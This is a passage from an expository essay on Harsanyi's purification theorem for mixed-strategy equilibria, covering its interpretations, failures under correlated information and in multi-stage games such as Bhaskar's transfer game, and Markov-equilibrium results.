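An action is *weakly dominated* if another action does at least as well against everything the opponents might do and better against something. In the T/B game, T weakly dominates B. Accounts of purification often say that payoff shocks can never produce a mixed strategy that uses a weakly dominated action. The usual argument is that if the opponent might play R, Row is strictly better off with T and will never choose B.

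The table above contradicts this. With shocks uniform on [−1, 1], Row plays the weakly dominated B half the time, however small the shocks are. The usual argument fails because the shocks also change Row's own payoffs. For a type whose shocks favor B, B earns more than T against L, so T no longer dominates it. The argument would be correct for Selten's trembles, which make Column play R by accident but don't change Row's payoffs. If every action must have positive probability, T is strictly better than B, and the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium has Row playing T and Column playing L.

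With unbounded shocks, Column occasionally plays R, and the result depends on how often. Before shocks, Row's advantage from playing T equals the probability of R, while her shocks are about ε in size. If ε is 0.01 and Column's shocks are normally distributed, they are practically never large enough to make him play R, so Row's own shocks still determine her choice. The same is true in the limit as ε goes to zero for any shock distribution with a finite mean, because the probability of R then shrinks faster than ε.

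Very large shocks can reverse this. Suppose Column's shock difference favors R by more than x with probability 1/√x, for every x above 1. At ε = 0.01 he needs a difference of 100 to choose R, which happens one time in ten. T is then ahead by 0.1, and if Row's shocks are worth at most 0.01, she always plays T. The Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with tails so heavy that it has no mean, is an intermediate case. If both players' shock differences follow it, the probability of R shrinks in proportion to ε, and Row plays T about 60% of the time in the limit. The common claim therefore holds for some shock distributions but not in general.

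The coordination game with c = 0 also shows why the choice of shocks matters. In this game B is weakly dominated, and both players choosing B is an irregular equilibrium. If the shocks are uniform on [−1, 1], half the types would choose A even if they were certain that the other player would choose B. This makes A much more attractive to everyone else, and when the shocks are small, the only equilibrium is for everybody to choose A. But if every type's shocks favour B, there is an equilibrium at every shock size in which everybody chooses B and almost every type strictly prefers B. An equilibrium can thus be a limit of disturbed equilibria under well-chosen shocks even though other slight changes in payoffs would destroy it.

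Bhaskar and Stinchcombe call a strategy profile *purifiable* if disturbed equilibria converge to it for some sequence of vanishing shocks, and *strongly purifiable* if they do so for every sequence. They define the terms for multi-stage games, but the distinction also applies to games with one stage. Harsanyi's theorem is that every regular equilibrium is strongly purifiable. In the T/B game, every equilibrium is purifiable but none is strongly purifiable, because shocks that lead to one mix rule out all the others.

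Bhaskar and Stinchcombe also consider a middle course, which they call *symmetric* purification, in which each player's shocks all have the same distribution. In the T/B game, Row's shock at (T, L) is then as likely to exceed her shock at (B, L) as to fall short of it, even if the common distribution is lopsided. With small bounded shocks, she plays T half the time. This restriction picks out one equilibrium from infinitely many, but nothing in the original payoff table justifies assuming that the shocks have the same distribution.

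## Does the theorem explain why players mix in the right proportions?

Harsanyi's theorem is about the equilibria of disturbed games. It explains what people do only if their situation resembles a disturbed game and they are close to one of its equilibria. Written out in full, the explanation is this:

1. Small private influences affect each player's payoffs.
2. These influences are independent across players and have continuous distributions, which all the players know.
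3. Each player chooses the best action given his or her own influences and correct expectations of how often the others choose each action.
4. Therefore the players choose their actions about as often as a mixed equilibrium prescribes.

The conclusion follows if the influences are small enough. The dispute is over whether the premises are true and which of them explains the proportions.

### What the private influences are

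Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) disagree with each other in *A Course in Game Theory* about how to interpret mixed equilibrium. One account they debate resembles Harsanyi's, except that the private influence on each player's choice has no effect on payoffs. In the concert game, for example, each person might have three equally likely moods. If the first person chooses Bach in two of these moods and the second in only one, they choose Bach with the equilibrium probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, though neither randomizes.

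Rubinstein raises three objections to this. First, people usually give reasons for their choices, so it is hard to accept that a deliberate choice depends on something that makes no difference to the person choosing. Second, the behavior is fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he eats for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs may change both his decisions and what other people expect him to do. Third, anyone who applies the theory should say what influences the choices, but theorists rarely do.

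Payoff shocks answer the objection about reasons, because a player who likes Left slightly better today has a reason to choose it. They do not satisfy the demand to name the influences on that choice. Rubinstein (1991) argues in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that a good model should include the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them. A shock that tips Row's decision is surely one of those factors, but the payoff table omits it. Osborne replies that people have access to so many random variables, such as the time the newspaper arrives, that there is no need to list them. That reply works better for the moods than for Harsanyi's shocks, since a late newspaper is not a payoff shock unless it changes how much someone likes one of the actions. Still, most people have passing inclinations and small private costs, so the premise that payoffs vary slightly is plausible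 in many settings.

The size of the shocks is more of a problem. They must be small for the frequencies to be close to the mixed equilibrium, but small shocks give players only a slight incentive to choose one action over another. A player who ignores such slight differences is effectively indifferent again, and has no reason to mix in the equilibrium proportions.

### Skewing Row's shocks

The breakfast objection suggests a test. Suppose something changes Row's inclinations, so that her shock difference r is uniform on [−1, 3] instead of [−1, 1]. Three quarters of her types now lean towards Up. Column's shocks don't change.

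If Row's cutoff is t, she plays Up with probability (3 − t)/4. Combining this with Column's unchanged rule gives

q = (1 − ε + 2ε²)/(5 + 4ε²)

p = 1/2 + ε(1 − 2q)/2,

where p is again the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. The table compares this case with the symmetric one and with the opposite skew, all at ε = 0.1.

| Row's shock difference | Types leaning to Up | Row's cutoff | Probability of Up | Probability of Left |
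|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−3, 1] | 25% | −1.111 | 0.528 | 0.222 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 50% | −0.060 | 0.530 | 0.201 |
| Uniform on [−1, 3] | 75% | 0.873 | 0.532 | 0.183 |

Row's cutoff changes a lot, but the probability of Up hardly changes. At ε = 0.01, the probability of Up is 0.503 in all three cases, and the probability of Left stays between 0.198 and 0.202.

This happens because Column's response offsets the shift in Row's shocks. If Row kept her old cutoff of −0.060 after her shocks shifted towards Up, she would play Up 76% of the time, and every type of Column would prefer Right. In the new equilibrium, Column plays Left slightly less often than before. This makes Up's expected payoff before shocks 0.087 lower than that of Row's other action, so only Row's types with r above 0.873 still choose Up.

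Osborne answers the breakfast objection in the same way. Suppose a manager offers a discount on days when she eats eggs and gets up before 7:30. If eggs become more expensive, she eats them less often, but moving the time limit from 7:30 to 8 may produce a new equilibrium. He adds that whether people would move from the old equilibrium to the new one depends on how they adjust.

### Why would the players know the distributions?

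It is odd that Harsanyi's players know exactly how the shocks to one another's payoffs are distributed but do not know the payoffs themselves.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the standard defense of the assumption that players know the distributions. If a player is unsure about a distribution, the model is incomplete, and the theorist should add the possible distributions to the player's uncertainty. Suppose Column thinks that Row's shocks are equally likely to come from [−3, 1] and from [−1, 3]. He can average the two into a single distribution, which the theorist can put in the model. On this view, the assumption is a tautology, because the distributions are part of the theorist's description of the situation.

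The defense does not establish that different players would use the same distribution. Aumann treats that as a separate assumption, the *common prior*, under which people assign different probabilities only because they have different information. He argues that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. In one of his zero-sum examples, sensible play is worth 1 to the first player, but without a common prior each player can expect to win 3.

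Disagreement about the shocks matters in the pennies game too. Suppose Row's shocks are uniform on [−1, 3], but Column believes they are uniform on [−1, 1] and assumes that Row knows this. He plays Left 20.1% of the time, as in the symmetric case. If Row anticipates that correctly, she keeps the old cutoff of −0.060 and plays Up 76% of the time. Making the shocks smaller does not fix this, because the probability of Up tends to 3/4. The limit is therefore independent of the shock distribution only if the players' expectations have adjusted to the actual distribution.

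But Column needs the distribution only to work out how often Row plays Up. If he already knew that frequency from experience, he could choose correctly while knowing nothing about her shocks. The explanation therefore doesn't require known distributions if the players have another way to form correct expectations. It does require the two players' shocks to be independent, which they aren't if the same news or weather affects both players' inclinations.

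### Where correct expectations come from

Aumann writes that the argument for equilibrium play in general sounds circular to many people, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". One player would play his part only if he believed that the other would play hers, and she would play hers only if she believed that he would play his.

In the pennies game, the players' rationality alone does not rule out any action. Row may play Up because she expects Left, Column may play Left because he expects Down, Row may play Down because she expects Right, and Column may play Right because he expects Up. Small shocks leave this cycle unchanged. Osborne and Rubinstein note that people who play a game repeatedly can learn how others behave by observing them, but that it is unclear how players could know this in a game played once. The coordination game adds a further difficulty because its disturbed version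 has three equilibria. There are therefore three sets of correct expectations, and Harsanyi's premises do not determine which of them the players hold.

One reply is that every Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, assumes correct expectations. Harsanyi set out to show that a player with the right expectations has a reason to act as a mixed equilibrium requires, and it is unfair to ask Harsanyi to explain the expectations as well. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts pure equilibria without question. Osborne similarly says that indifference is not unique to mixed strategies, since a player in a repeated game is also indifferent between the equilibrium strategy and many others.

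Mixed equilibria, however, require much more accurate expectations than pure ones. In the coordination game, a player should choose A unless the other player's chance of choosing B is above 2/3, so a rough idea of the other's behavior is enough. In the pennies game with symmetric shocks and ε = 0.1, a Row who expects Left 20% of the time plays Up with probability 0.50. If she expects it 21% of the time, she plays Up with probability 0.75. At ε = 0.01, the same error of one percentage point makes every type of Row play Up. She would have to watch about 1,600 rounds to estimate the frequency of Left with a standard error of one percentage point.

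Smaller shocks bring the equilibrium of the disturbed game closer to the mixed equilibrium, but they also make each player's behavior more sensitive to errors in their expectations about the other player. A later section discusses whether people can learn such exact expectations.

### Do the shocks or the expectations explain the proportions?

The exact distribution of the shocks hardly matters, which one can count in Harsanyi's favor. An analyst rarely knows anything about people's private inclinations, so an explanation that depended on their distribution would be of little use. With the theorem, the analyst can predict frequencies from the payoff table alone.

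The same fact can count against him, because if widely different shocks produce the same frequencies, the shocks do not determine those frequencies. In the pennies game, Row plays Up about half the time because Column would otherwise clearly prefer one action, just as in the calculation without shocks. The shocks determine the proportions only in irregular cases such as the T/B game.

But expectations without shocks would not be enough either, because in the original pennies game no expectation about Column gives Row a reason to play Up half the time. With shocks, each expectation near one fifth determines how often Row plays Up, and one of those frequencies is consistent with Column's behavior.

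Harsanyi therefore partly answers the complaint about proportions. He explains why a player with the right expectations does not drift to some other mix, but not why the players have those expectations, which determine the proportions of one half and one fifth in the pennies game.

### Mixing in order to be unpredictable

The oldest reading of a mixed strategy is that a player randomizes on purpose, to keep the opponent from guessing the action. The usual theory of rational choice offers little support for this reading. Icard points out in *Why Be Random?* that, on the familiar Bayesian picture, an agent may decide at random only when the options look equally attractive. Randomizing is then never better than picking one of them.

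Osborne offers a reason for games in which the players' interests are strictly opposed, where the equilibrium mix may be the one that gives a player the highest guaranteed payoff. In ordinary matching pennies, where the 4 in the table is a 1, Row can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 only by mixing evenly, so a cautious player has a strict reason to choose the equilibrium proportions.

The reason does not extend to the pennies game itself. Row can guarantee herself at most 4/5, by playing Up one time in five. Her equilibrium mix, Up half the time, guarantees only 1/2, because Column might always play Right. Column can guarantee himself at most 1/2, by mixing evenly, but his equilibrium mix guarantees only 1/5. Each player's best guarantee equals their equilibrium payoff, so a cautious player loses nothing by choosing the mix that secures it. But if both do so, they are not in equilibrium,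 since Row would do better to play Up every time.

There is evidence that many people like to randomize. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had subjects make the same choice twenty times in each of four domains, and 52% varied their choices in all four, while 17% varied them in none. This weakens the complaint that people do not randomize, but it does not explain the proportions, because a taste for mixing gives players no reason to choose the probabilities that keep an opponent indifferent.

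### Frequencies in a population

A mixed strategy can be read as the fractions of a population playing each action, where each member sticks to one action. This answers the complaint about randomizing, but Gilboa and Matsui object that it does not explain the proportions. Osborne and Rubinstein, in their lecture notes, ask what evolutionary forces would rule out other steady states. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* also notes that some games do not draw their players from larger populations, so this reading does not apply to them. Two governments negotiating over a border are an example.

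Harsanyi's account fits this reading well if the shocks are lasting differences between people. The people who like Up best then play Up, and almost all of them would do worse by switching, whereas in the plain version anyone could switch without losing anything. The fractions of people playing each action still depend on what people expect the other population to do.

### A mix as the opponent's belief

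Aumann says he takes Harsanyi's reasoning one step further. Even without payoff shocks, a player does not know what the opponent will do. In matching pennies, each player knows his own action, assigns probability 1/2 to each of the other's actions, and knows that the other thinks the same about him. The probabilities describe what the players believe about each other, so neither player has to randomize or keep to any proportions.

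Aumann also derives the beliefs from more basic assumptions. Suppose the players share a prior over everything uncertain, including their own actions, and it is common knowledge that each maximizes expected payoff given his or her information. *Common knowledge* means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann proves that the prior must then be a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player who learns only his or her own action can gain by switching to another.

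In the pennies game this settles the matter. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities of Up-Left, Up-Right, Down-Left and Down-Right. Row is willing to play Up only if 4a ≥ b, and Down only if d ≥ 4c. Column is willing to play Left only if c ≥ a, and Right only if b ≥ d. Putting these together gives

b ≤ 4a ≤ 4c ≤ d ≤ b,

so all five terms are equal. It follows that a and c are 1/10 while b and d are 4/10, which is what results when Row plays Up half the time and Column independently plays Left a fifth of the time. Aumann's assumptions thus lead to the mixed equilibrium without any payoff shocks.

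This answers the question about expectations better than Harsanyi does, but mostly by assuming a common prior. A shared prior that covers the players' own actions already commits them to agreeing on how likely each action is. Without it, the cycle of reasons described above permits almost any belief. The assumptions also allow more than one answer in most games. In the coordination game, for example, they also allow a prior that puts probability 1/2 on both players choosing A and 1/2 on both choosing B. Aumann himself finds mixed equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural", because in them the players act as if each always knew what the others believed about him.

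The belief reading also predicts very little about play, so beliefs alone do not explain why analysts observe particular frequencies. Osborne and Rubinstein observe that it requires only that each player choose some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. Row may play Up every time or never, and either is consistent with Column's belief that Row will play Up with probability one half. Players may even choose actions that have probability zero in the equilibrium. In the T/B game, Column may be certain that Row will play T, but Row could play B, which is just as good for her against L.

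### When the opponent might discover the mix

Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting mixed strategy equilibria*, combine the idea of concealment with Harsanyi's use of private information. In their model of two-player games, each player has a private belief about how likely the opponent is to find out his or her mixed strategy. They show that, in almost all games, for any regular equilibrium of the original game, the model has an equilibrium that approximates it and gives almost every type a strict incentive to play its equilibrium strategy.

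Ordinary matching pennies shows how this can work. Suppose Row plays Up with probability p, and Column discovers p but not which action she will play. His best response leaves her with an expected payoff equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest at p = 1/2. If he has not discovered her mix and plays Left half the time, all her mixes are equally good. Even a slight chance of discovery therefore makes the even mix strictly better than any other, which gives her a reason of her own to randomize deliberately and in the right proportions.

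In the coordination game, by contrast, a player whose strategy the other discovers does best by choosing A for certain, because the other then chooses A too. Suppose the other player, when he has discovered nothing, chooses B slightly more than two thirds of the time. Then players who think discovery very unlikely choose B, and the rest choose A. Nobody gains by randomizing, and the mix exists only in the opponent's uncertainty about what a player will choose, as it does with payoff shocks.

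In matching pennies, the fear of discovery also makes it less important for Row to have exact expectations about Column's play. If Row thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Column will discover her mix, mixing evenly is her best choice as long as she expects an uninformed Column to play Left between about 45% and 55% of the time. If she thinks the chance is one in a hundred, the range shrinks to between 49.5% and 50.5%.

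## Where purification fails: shared information and games with several stages

Harsanyi's theorem requires that payoff shocks be independent across players and that the equilibrium be regular. Both conditions can easily fail, because people who follow the same news have related inclinations, and games with several stages often contain the exact payoff ties that regularity rules out.

### When the players' information is related

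Suppose the weather alone determines both players' shocks in the pennies game, so that Row's shock difference r always equals Column's shock difference k. Each player then knows the other's payoffs exactly. Each day they play an ordinary game whose payoffs differ slightly from those in the table, and its only equilibrium is again mixed. Row plays Up with probability (1 + εr)/2 and Column plays Left with probability (1 − εr)/5. These probabilities change a little with the weather, but the players still have to randomize every day.

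Purification can also fail when the players' information is much more loosely connected. Radner and Rosenthal (1982), in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, give an example that uses ordinary matching pennies. Chance draws two numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then shows Row only the smaller, x₁, and Column only the larger, x₂. The numbers do not affect payoffs, but each player could use his or her own number in place of a coin.

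In any equilibrium of this game, almost every type must think that the opponent is equally likely to choose either action. The two payoffs add up to 1, and each player can secure an expected payoff of 1/2 by mixing evenly, so each expects exactly 1/2. A type who thought one of the opponent's actions more likely could earn more than 1/2 by responding to it, so if such types had positive probability, the player's average payoff would be above 1/2.

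Pure strategies cannot produce these beliefs. Let U be the set of numbers at which Row plays Up. When Column sees x₂, Column knows that x₁ is uniform between 0 and x₂, so for almost every x₂, U must fill exactly half of that interval. Subtracting one such interval from another shows that U must also fill half of the interval from 0.30 to 0.31, and half of every other interval, however short. No set does this, because by Lebesgue's density theorem a set of positive length fills nearly all of some very short intervals.

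If the two numbers were independent, Column could learn nothing about Row's number from his own. U would then only have to fill half of the whole range, so Row could play Up whenever her number was above 1/2. Radner and Rosenthal prove that a pure equilibrium exists whenever the players have independent signals of this sort. Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, allow the players' information to be related through a common factor with finitely many values, such as whether it is raining. A pure strategy can have the right frequencies for each of finitely many values, but in the triangle example it would need them for every one of the infinitely many values of x₂.

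### Approximate purification

Row can approximate the impossible set by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal strips and playing Up on the odd-numbered strips and Down on the even-numbered ones. A Column who sees a number near 0.5 then thinks Up has a probability between 0.50 and about 0.51. If Column uses the same strips for Left and Right, neither player could raise their average payoff by more than 0.01 by choosing differently, and thinner strips would make the possible gain even smaller.

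Aumann, Radner, Rosenthal and two co-authors proved a general result of this kind in *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983). As Hosoya and Yu state it in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games with Infinite Action* (2021), for any chosen tolerance, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one that changes expected payoffs by less than that tolerance, whatever the other players do. The players' signals need not be independent, but each must be *conditionally atomless*, meaning that even someone who knew all the other players' signals would give probability zero to each of its possible values. The triangle satisfies this condition, but the weather example violates it because Row's signal reveals Column's exactly, so she could predict any pure strategy of his.

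The 1983 theorem covers games with finitely many actions. Hosoya and Yu extend it to games with infinitely many actions, such as a game in which a firm can choose any quantity up to its capacity. In such games an exact pure equivalent may not exist even if the signals are independent, so an approximate one is often the best available.

These results answer the complaint that people do not randomize, but not the complaint about proportions. In Radner and Rosenthal's theorem, the signals can be irrelevant to payoffs, so a player who is indifferent without a signal remains indifferent with one. In the strip example, many types even have a slight incentive to deviate. Column always considers Up at least as likely as Down, so he does at least as well by always playing Right, yet the pattern requires him to play Left about half the time.

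### Small errors about a common payoff

Correlated shocks can also eliminate equilibria that independent shocks preserve. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) study this effect in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, where the players are uncertain about the same feature of the game and each observes it with a small private error.

In the coordination game, suppose that anyone who chooses A receives an extra amount θ, which may be negative. Chance draws θ uniformly from a wide range, say −5 to 5. Each player sees θ plus an independent error of at most 0.01. If a player sees the value x and expects the other to choose B with probability π, A is ahead by

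2 − 3π + x.

When x is above 1, A is better whatever the other player does. If a player sees a value just below 1, the other player is about equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower value, and chooses A after seeing a value above 1. So π is at most about 1/2, A's payoff advantage is at least about 1.5, and the first player also chooses A. The same reasoning applies to successively lower values until 2 − 3/2 + x reaches zero, at x = −1/2.

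A similar chain of reasoning starts from values of x below −2, where B is better whatever the other player does, and extends upwards until it also stops at −1/2. In the only equilibrium, therefore, each player chooses A after seeing a value above −1/2 and B after seeing a value below it. If θ is 0, the payoffs are those of the original coordination game, and both players choose A. The mixed equilibrium and the equilibrium in which both choose B no longer exist, however small the errors are.

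With Harsanyi's independent shocks, all types hold the same belief about how often the other player chooses B, and that belief can be close to 0, 2/3 or 1. In Carlsson and van Damme's model, a player at the cutoff always thinks the other is equally likely to be on either side of it. This rules out the belief of 2/3 that the mixed equilibrium requires. It also explains why the players choose A, which is *risk dominant*, meaning that it is the better action against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either one.

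Besides correlation, the two models differ in what the players believe before they see their signals. Harsanyi's players know from the start that the payoffs are close to those in the table. Carlsson and van Damme's players must think that very different games are possible, because the chains of reasoning can start only if some values of θ make one action better regardless of what the other player does.

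### Why games with several stages contain ties

Suppose an entrant decides whether to enter a market and, if it enters, the incumbent decides whether to fight or accommodate. The payoff table has four cells because each firm has two strategies. But the game has only three possible endings, since the incumbent's plan makes no difference if the entrant stays out. The two cells where the entrant stays out therefore contain the same payoffs, and changing the payoffs at that ending changes both cells together.

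Tables with such equalities have measure zero among all tables of that size, so Harsanyi's result about almost all games does not cover them. Games with many periods have further ties, because players can reach the same situation by different routes and face the same payoffs from then on.

### The transfer game

The best-known failure comes from Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, who studies transfers from the young to the old. Each person lives for two periods. The young have goods to consume and the old have none, and a young person can give something to the old person alive at the time. In a simple numerical version, giving costs 1, and receiving a transfer in old age is worth 2. A person's payoff depends on his or her own choice and the choice of the next person:

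| | Next person gives | Next person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives** | 1 | −1 |
| **Keeps** | 2 | 0 |

Everyone gets 1 if all the young give, and 0 if none do. If people know the whole history, they can sustain transfers with pure strategies in which each person gives if every earlier person gave, and otherwise keeps. Someone who keeps when everyone before has given loses the transfer in old age and gets 0 instead of 1. Once someone has kept, nobody will give again, so keeping is best.

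Now suppose each young person sees only what the previous person did. Call three successive people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann will give only if this makes Bob more likely to give to her. But Bob's payoff depends only on his own choice and Carol's, and Carol does not see what Ann did. Bob therefore faces the same choice whether Ann gave or kept. If Carol follows a pure strategy, Bob's two actions give him different payoffs in the table, so the same action is strictly better for him whatever Ann did. He ignores what Ann did, so Ann keeps. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so nobody gives.

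Letting people remember a little more does not help, by an argument that Pei (2023) sets out in lecture slides on limited memories and purification. The last person who can see Ann's choice ignores it because the next person cannot see it. The person before that then has no reason to respond to it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier person, back to Bob.

Mixed strategies make transfers possible again. Suppose Bob gives for certain if Ann gave, and gives with probability 1/2 if she kept. Ann gets 2 − 1 = 1 by giving and 2 × 1/2 = 1 by keeping, so she is indifferent. If everyone follows this rule, everyone is indifferent and therefore willing to follow it. Transfers then take place in every period, and nobody has to randomize unless someone has kept.

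Payoff shocks destroy this equilibrium. Let each young person privately get an extra εd from giving, with d uniform on [−1, 1]. One might hope that after Ann keeps, the more generous half of the possible Bobs would give and the rest would keep, as the mixed equilibrium requires. To check this, let g be the probability that Carol gives if Bob gives, and h the probability that she gives if he keeps. For Bob, giving is ahead by

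2(g − h) − 1 + εd.

This expression does not depend on Ann, so if the more generous half of the Bobs give when she has kept, the same half give when she has given. Bob therefore gives equally often in both cases. The same reasoning applies to Carol, so g = h. Giving then yields 1 − εd less than keeping, and everybody keeps for any ε below 1. Bhaskar finds that the payoff shocks eliminate the mixed equilibria in this way, leaving only the equilibrium without transfers.

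In the pennies game, the shocks replace Column's tie with a threshold that makes him play Left a fifth of the time. In the transfer game, Bob faces the same tie after both histories, but he must always give after one and give half the time after the other, which a single threshold cannot produce. The equilibrium is also far from regular. A regular equilibrium has no others arbitrarily close to it, but here any g and h that differ by 1/2 make everyone indifferent, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 would work as well as 1 and 1/2.

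The argument assumes that Bob's shock is independent of Ann's conduct. Suppose instead that he is slightly grateful, so that d is uniform on [0, 1] if Ann gave and on [−1, 1] if she kept. If everyone gives when d is above 0, they give with probability 1 after a transfer and 1/2 after a failure to give. Then g − h = 1/2, which makes 0 the correct cutoff. The mixed equilibrium is now the limit of pure ones, and arbitrarily weak gratitude is enough. Whether Bhaskar's result seems damaging to the mixed equilibrium therefore depends partly on whether people's small inclinations respond to how others have behaved.

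### Short memories and Markov equilibria

In *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) turn the transfer example into a general theorem about *Markov* strategies, which depend on the past only through the current state of the game. The state includes whatever affects present and future payoffs, such as a firm's capacity, but not past conduct that no longer affects them. In the transfer game, a Markov strategy cannot depend on whether the previous person gave.

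The theorem assumes that only one player moves at a time and that every player, with at most one exception, has a limited life and cannot observe sufficiently old events. Under these conditions, every purifiable equilibrium is Markov. Mixed Markov equilibria may be purifiable, but equilibria in which players reward or punish payoff-irrelevant behavior are not. This holds for any shock distribution, as long as the shocks are independent over time and across players and depend on the past only through the state.

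Their main example repeats the entry game with one long-lived incumbent and a new entrant each period, who sees only what happened in the previous period. Suppose that, compared with accommodating entry, fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff that period by 1 and having the entrant stay out raises it by 1. Suppose also that the incumbent's discount factor is 0.9. In one mixed equilibrium, the incumbent would fight entry half the time, which makes entrants indifferent between entering and staying out. Entrants enter with probability 0.56 if they see that the incumbent accommodated in the previous period, and otherwise stay out. This makes the incumbent indifferent between fighting and accommodating, and nobody enters on the path of play.

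With payoff shocks, the incumbent fights equally often after every history, because tomorrow's entrant will see only today's outcome. An entrant then has no reason to care whether the incumbent accommodated last time, so fighting no longer deters anyone. When the shocks are small, every entrant enters and the incumbent always accommodates.

The theorem does not extend to simultaneous moves, because two players can then give each other a reason to condition on the past. Bhaskar and colleagues construct a version of the entry game in which the incumbent chooses whether to fight without seeing whether the entrant has entered. Entrants stay out and the incumbent fights as long as the previous entrant stayed out and the incumbent fought. After any other outcome, entrants enter and the incumbent accommodates. The incumbent cannot restore deterrence alone, because fighting an entrant who enters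 does not return play to the old pattern. If the incumbent is patient enough, everyone has a strict incentive to follow these rules, so small shocks do not change their behavior.

The theorem also requires each signal to concern only one action. In another of their examples, which has the same costs and benefits as the numerical transfer game above, each person learns only how many of the previous two people gave. Everyone gives if the number is two and keeps otherwise. Someone who sees two will receive a transfer only if they give. Someone who sees one does not know which of the two kept. If they think it was probably the more recent one, they strictly prefer to keep, since the next person would then see at most one transfer whatever they do now. The incentives are strict, so the equilibrium can be purified. Transfers can therefore be sustained even though these people know less about their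 immediate predecessor than Bob knows about Ann.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Row and Column repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the transfer game. In each period, they simultaneously choose whether to keep 1 or pay it to give the other player 2. Each does better by keeping, whatever the other does, but both do better if both give than if both keep. They see each other's past choices perfectly and value a payoff in the next period at 0.8 of the same payoff in the current period.

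In one mixed equilibrium, each player gives with probability 0.9 if the other gave last period and 0.275 if the other kept. Giving costs 1 now and raises the chance of receiving 2 next period by 0.625. Discounted by a factor of 0.8, that gain is worth 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 = 1 today, so both players are always indifferent between giving and keeping. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki used equilibria of this type in 2002 to study players who observe each other imperfectly. Such equilibria are useful there because each player is willing to follow the rule whatever they believe the other has seen.

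Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study payoff shocks that are independent across players and periods. They show that, for almost every shock distribution, such shocks cannot purify these mixed equilibria if players in the disturbed game can also remember only one period.

In the numerical example, if Row gave last period, Column gives today with probability 0.9, whether or not he gave himself. Since only today's actions will affect what happens next, Row faces the same choice whether both players gave last period or only she did. Payoff shocks would make her give equally often in the two cases, but the equilibrium requires a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.275 in the other. Slight differences in Column's behavior cannot separate the cases, because Row would have to be so sensitive to them that the much larger difference between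 0.9 and 0.275 would make her choose one action with certainty.

If the players of the disturbed game can remember everything, however, Bhaskar and colleagues show that any completely mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which each action has positive probability after every history, is purifiable. When the shocks are small, a small difference in Row's expected future payoff changes how often she gives. Column can create that difference by letting his later behavior depend slightly on events further back. He too needs an incentive to do so, which must come from Row's behavior later still, and so on without end.

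Purification works in the repeated game if players have unlimited memory, but the explanation is less convincing than Harsanyi's original one. His players needed to know only their own small payoff shocks and the probabilities of the opponent's actions. In the repeated game, players must also respond correctly to the slight effects of arbitrarily old events. In their later article, Bhaskar and colleagues doubted that such strategies would survive noise in the players' information. They also left open whether some finite memory longer than one period would be enough.

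### A positive result for Markov equilibria

Doraszelski and Escobar (2009), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, show that purification works well for a large class of games played over time. In a dynamic stochastic game, players choose actions in each period, and those actions and the current state determine their payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. Economists use such games to model, for example, firms' decisions to invest and to enter or leave an industry. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, every player uses a Markov strategy that is optimal from every state onwards.

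The proof relies on reducing a long game to one-shot games. If we hold fixed what each future state is worth to the players, the choice in the current state is an ordinary one-shot game. For example, suppose Up-Left gives Row an immediate payoff of 3 and leads to a state whose discounted value to her is 1, while every other outcome leads to a state worth 0. Row then treats Up-Left as worth 4, as in the pennies game. But the value of a future state depends on the equilibrium strategies, so we have to solve the one-shot games together.

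This gives a single system of equations for the whole equilibrium. Doraszelski and Escobar call an equilibrium regular if the Jacobian matrix of the system has full rank, which reduces to Harsanyi's condition when players give no weight to the future. They prove that, for almost all payoffs, every Markov perfect equilibrium is regular. The game then has finitely many such equilibria. Each one shifts only slightly when payoffs change slightly, and each is a limit of equilibria in which the players receive small private shocks at each decision. The proof of this last result adapts the short proof by Govindan, Reny and Robson.

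Their theorem covers only Markov equilibria, so it does not conflict with the failures above. In Bhaskar's mixed equilibrium, transfers depend on whether the previous person gave, which does not affect current payoffs. The game's only Markov perfect equilibrium has no transfers, and everyone in it strictly prefers to keep.

Adding the previous outcome to the state does not get around this. It would make the mixed equilibrium of the entry game Markov, because entrants could treat "accommodated last time" and "fought last time" as different states. But payoffs in the two states would be exactly equal, so the game would be one of the exceptions excluded by "almost all". Bhaskar and colleagues point out that shocks cannot purify the equilibrium if they do not depend on the previous outcome.

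The same article uses Doraszelski and Escobar's theorem to prove a partial converse. For almost all payoffs in a class of games with sequential moves and short memories, every Markov equilibrium in which behavior does not depend on the date can be purified. In those games, being Markov is therefore nearly necessary and sufficient for purification.

### Shocks at the end of the game

The models above draw new shocks for each decision, so one choice reveals nothing about the shocks that will affect a later one. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe instead attach the shocks to the endings of a finite game. A player who moves twice then has the same shocks both times, so an unexpected first move may be evidence about the second.

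This matters in the *centipede game*, where two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. In a short version, Row can stop at once, which gives her 1 and Column 0. If she continues, Column can stop, which gives Row 0 and Column 2. If he also continues, Row chooses between stopping, which gives her 3 and Column 1, and continuing, which gives her 2 and Column 4. *Backward induction* solves the game from the last move. Row would stop there because 3 is more than 2. Column would therefore stop at his turn, since he gets 2 instead of 1, and so Row stops at the start.

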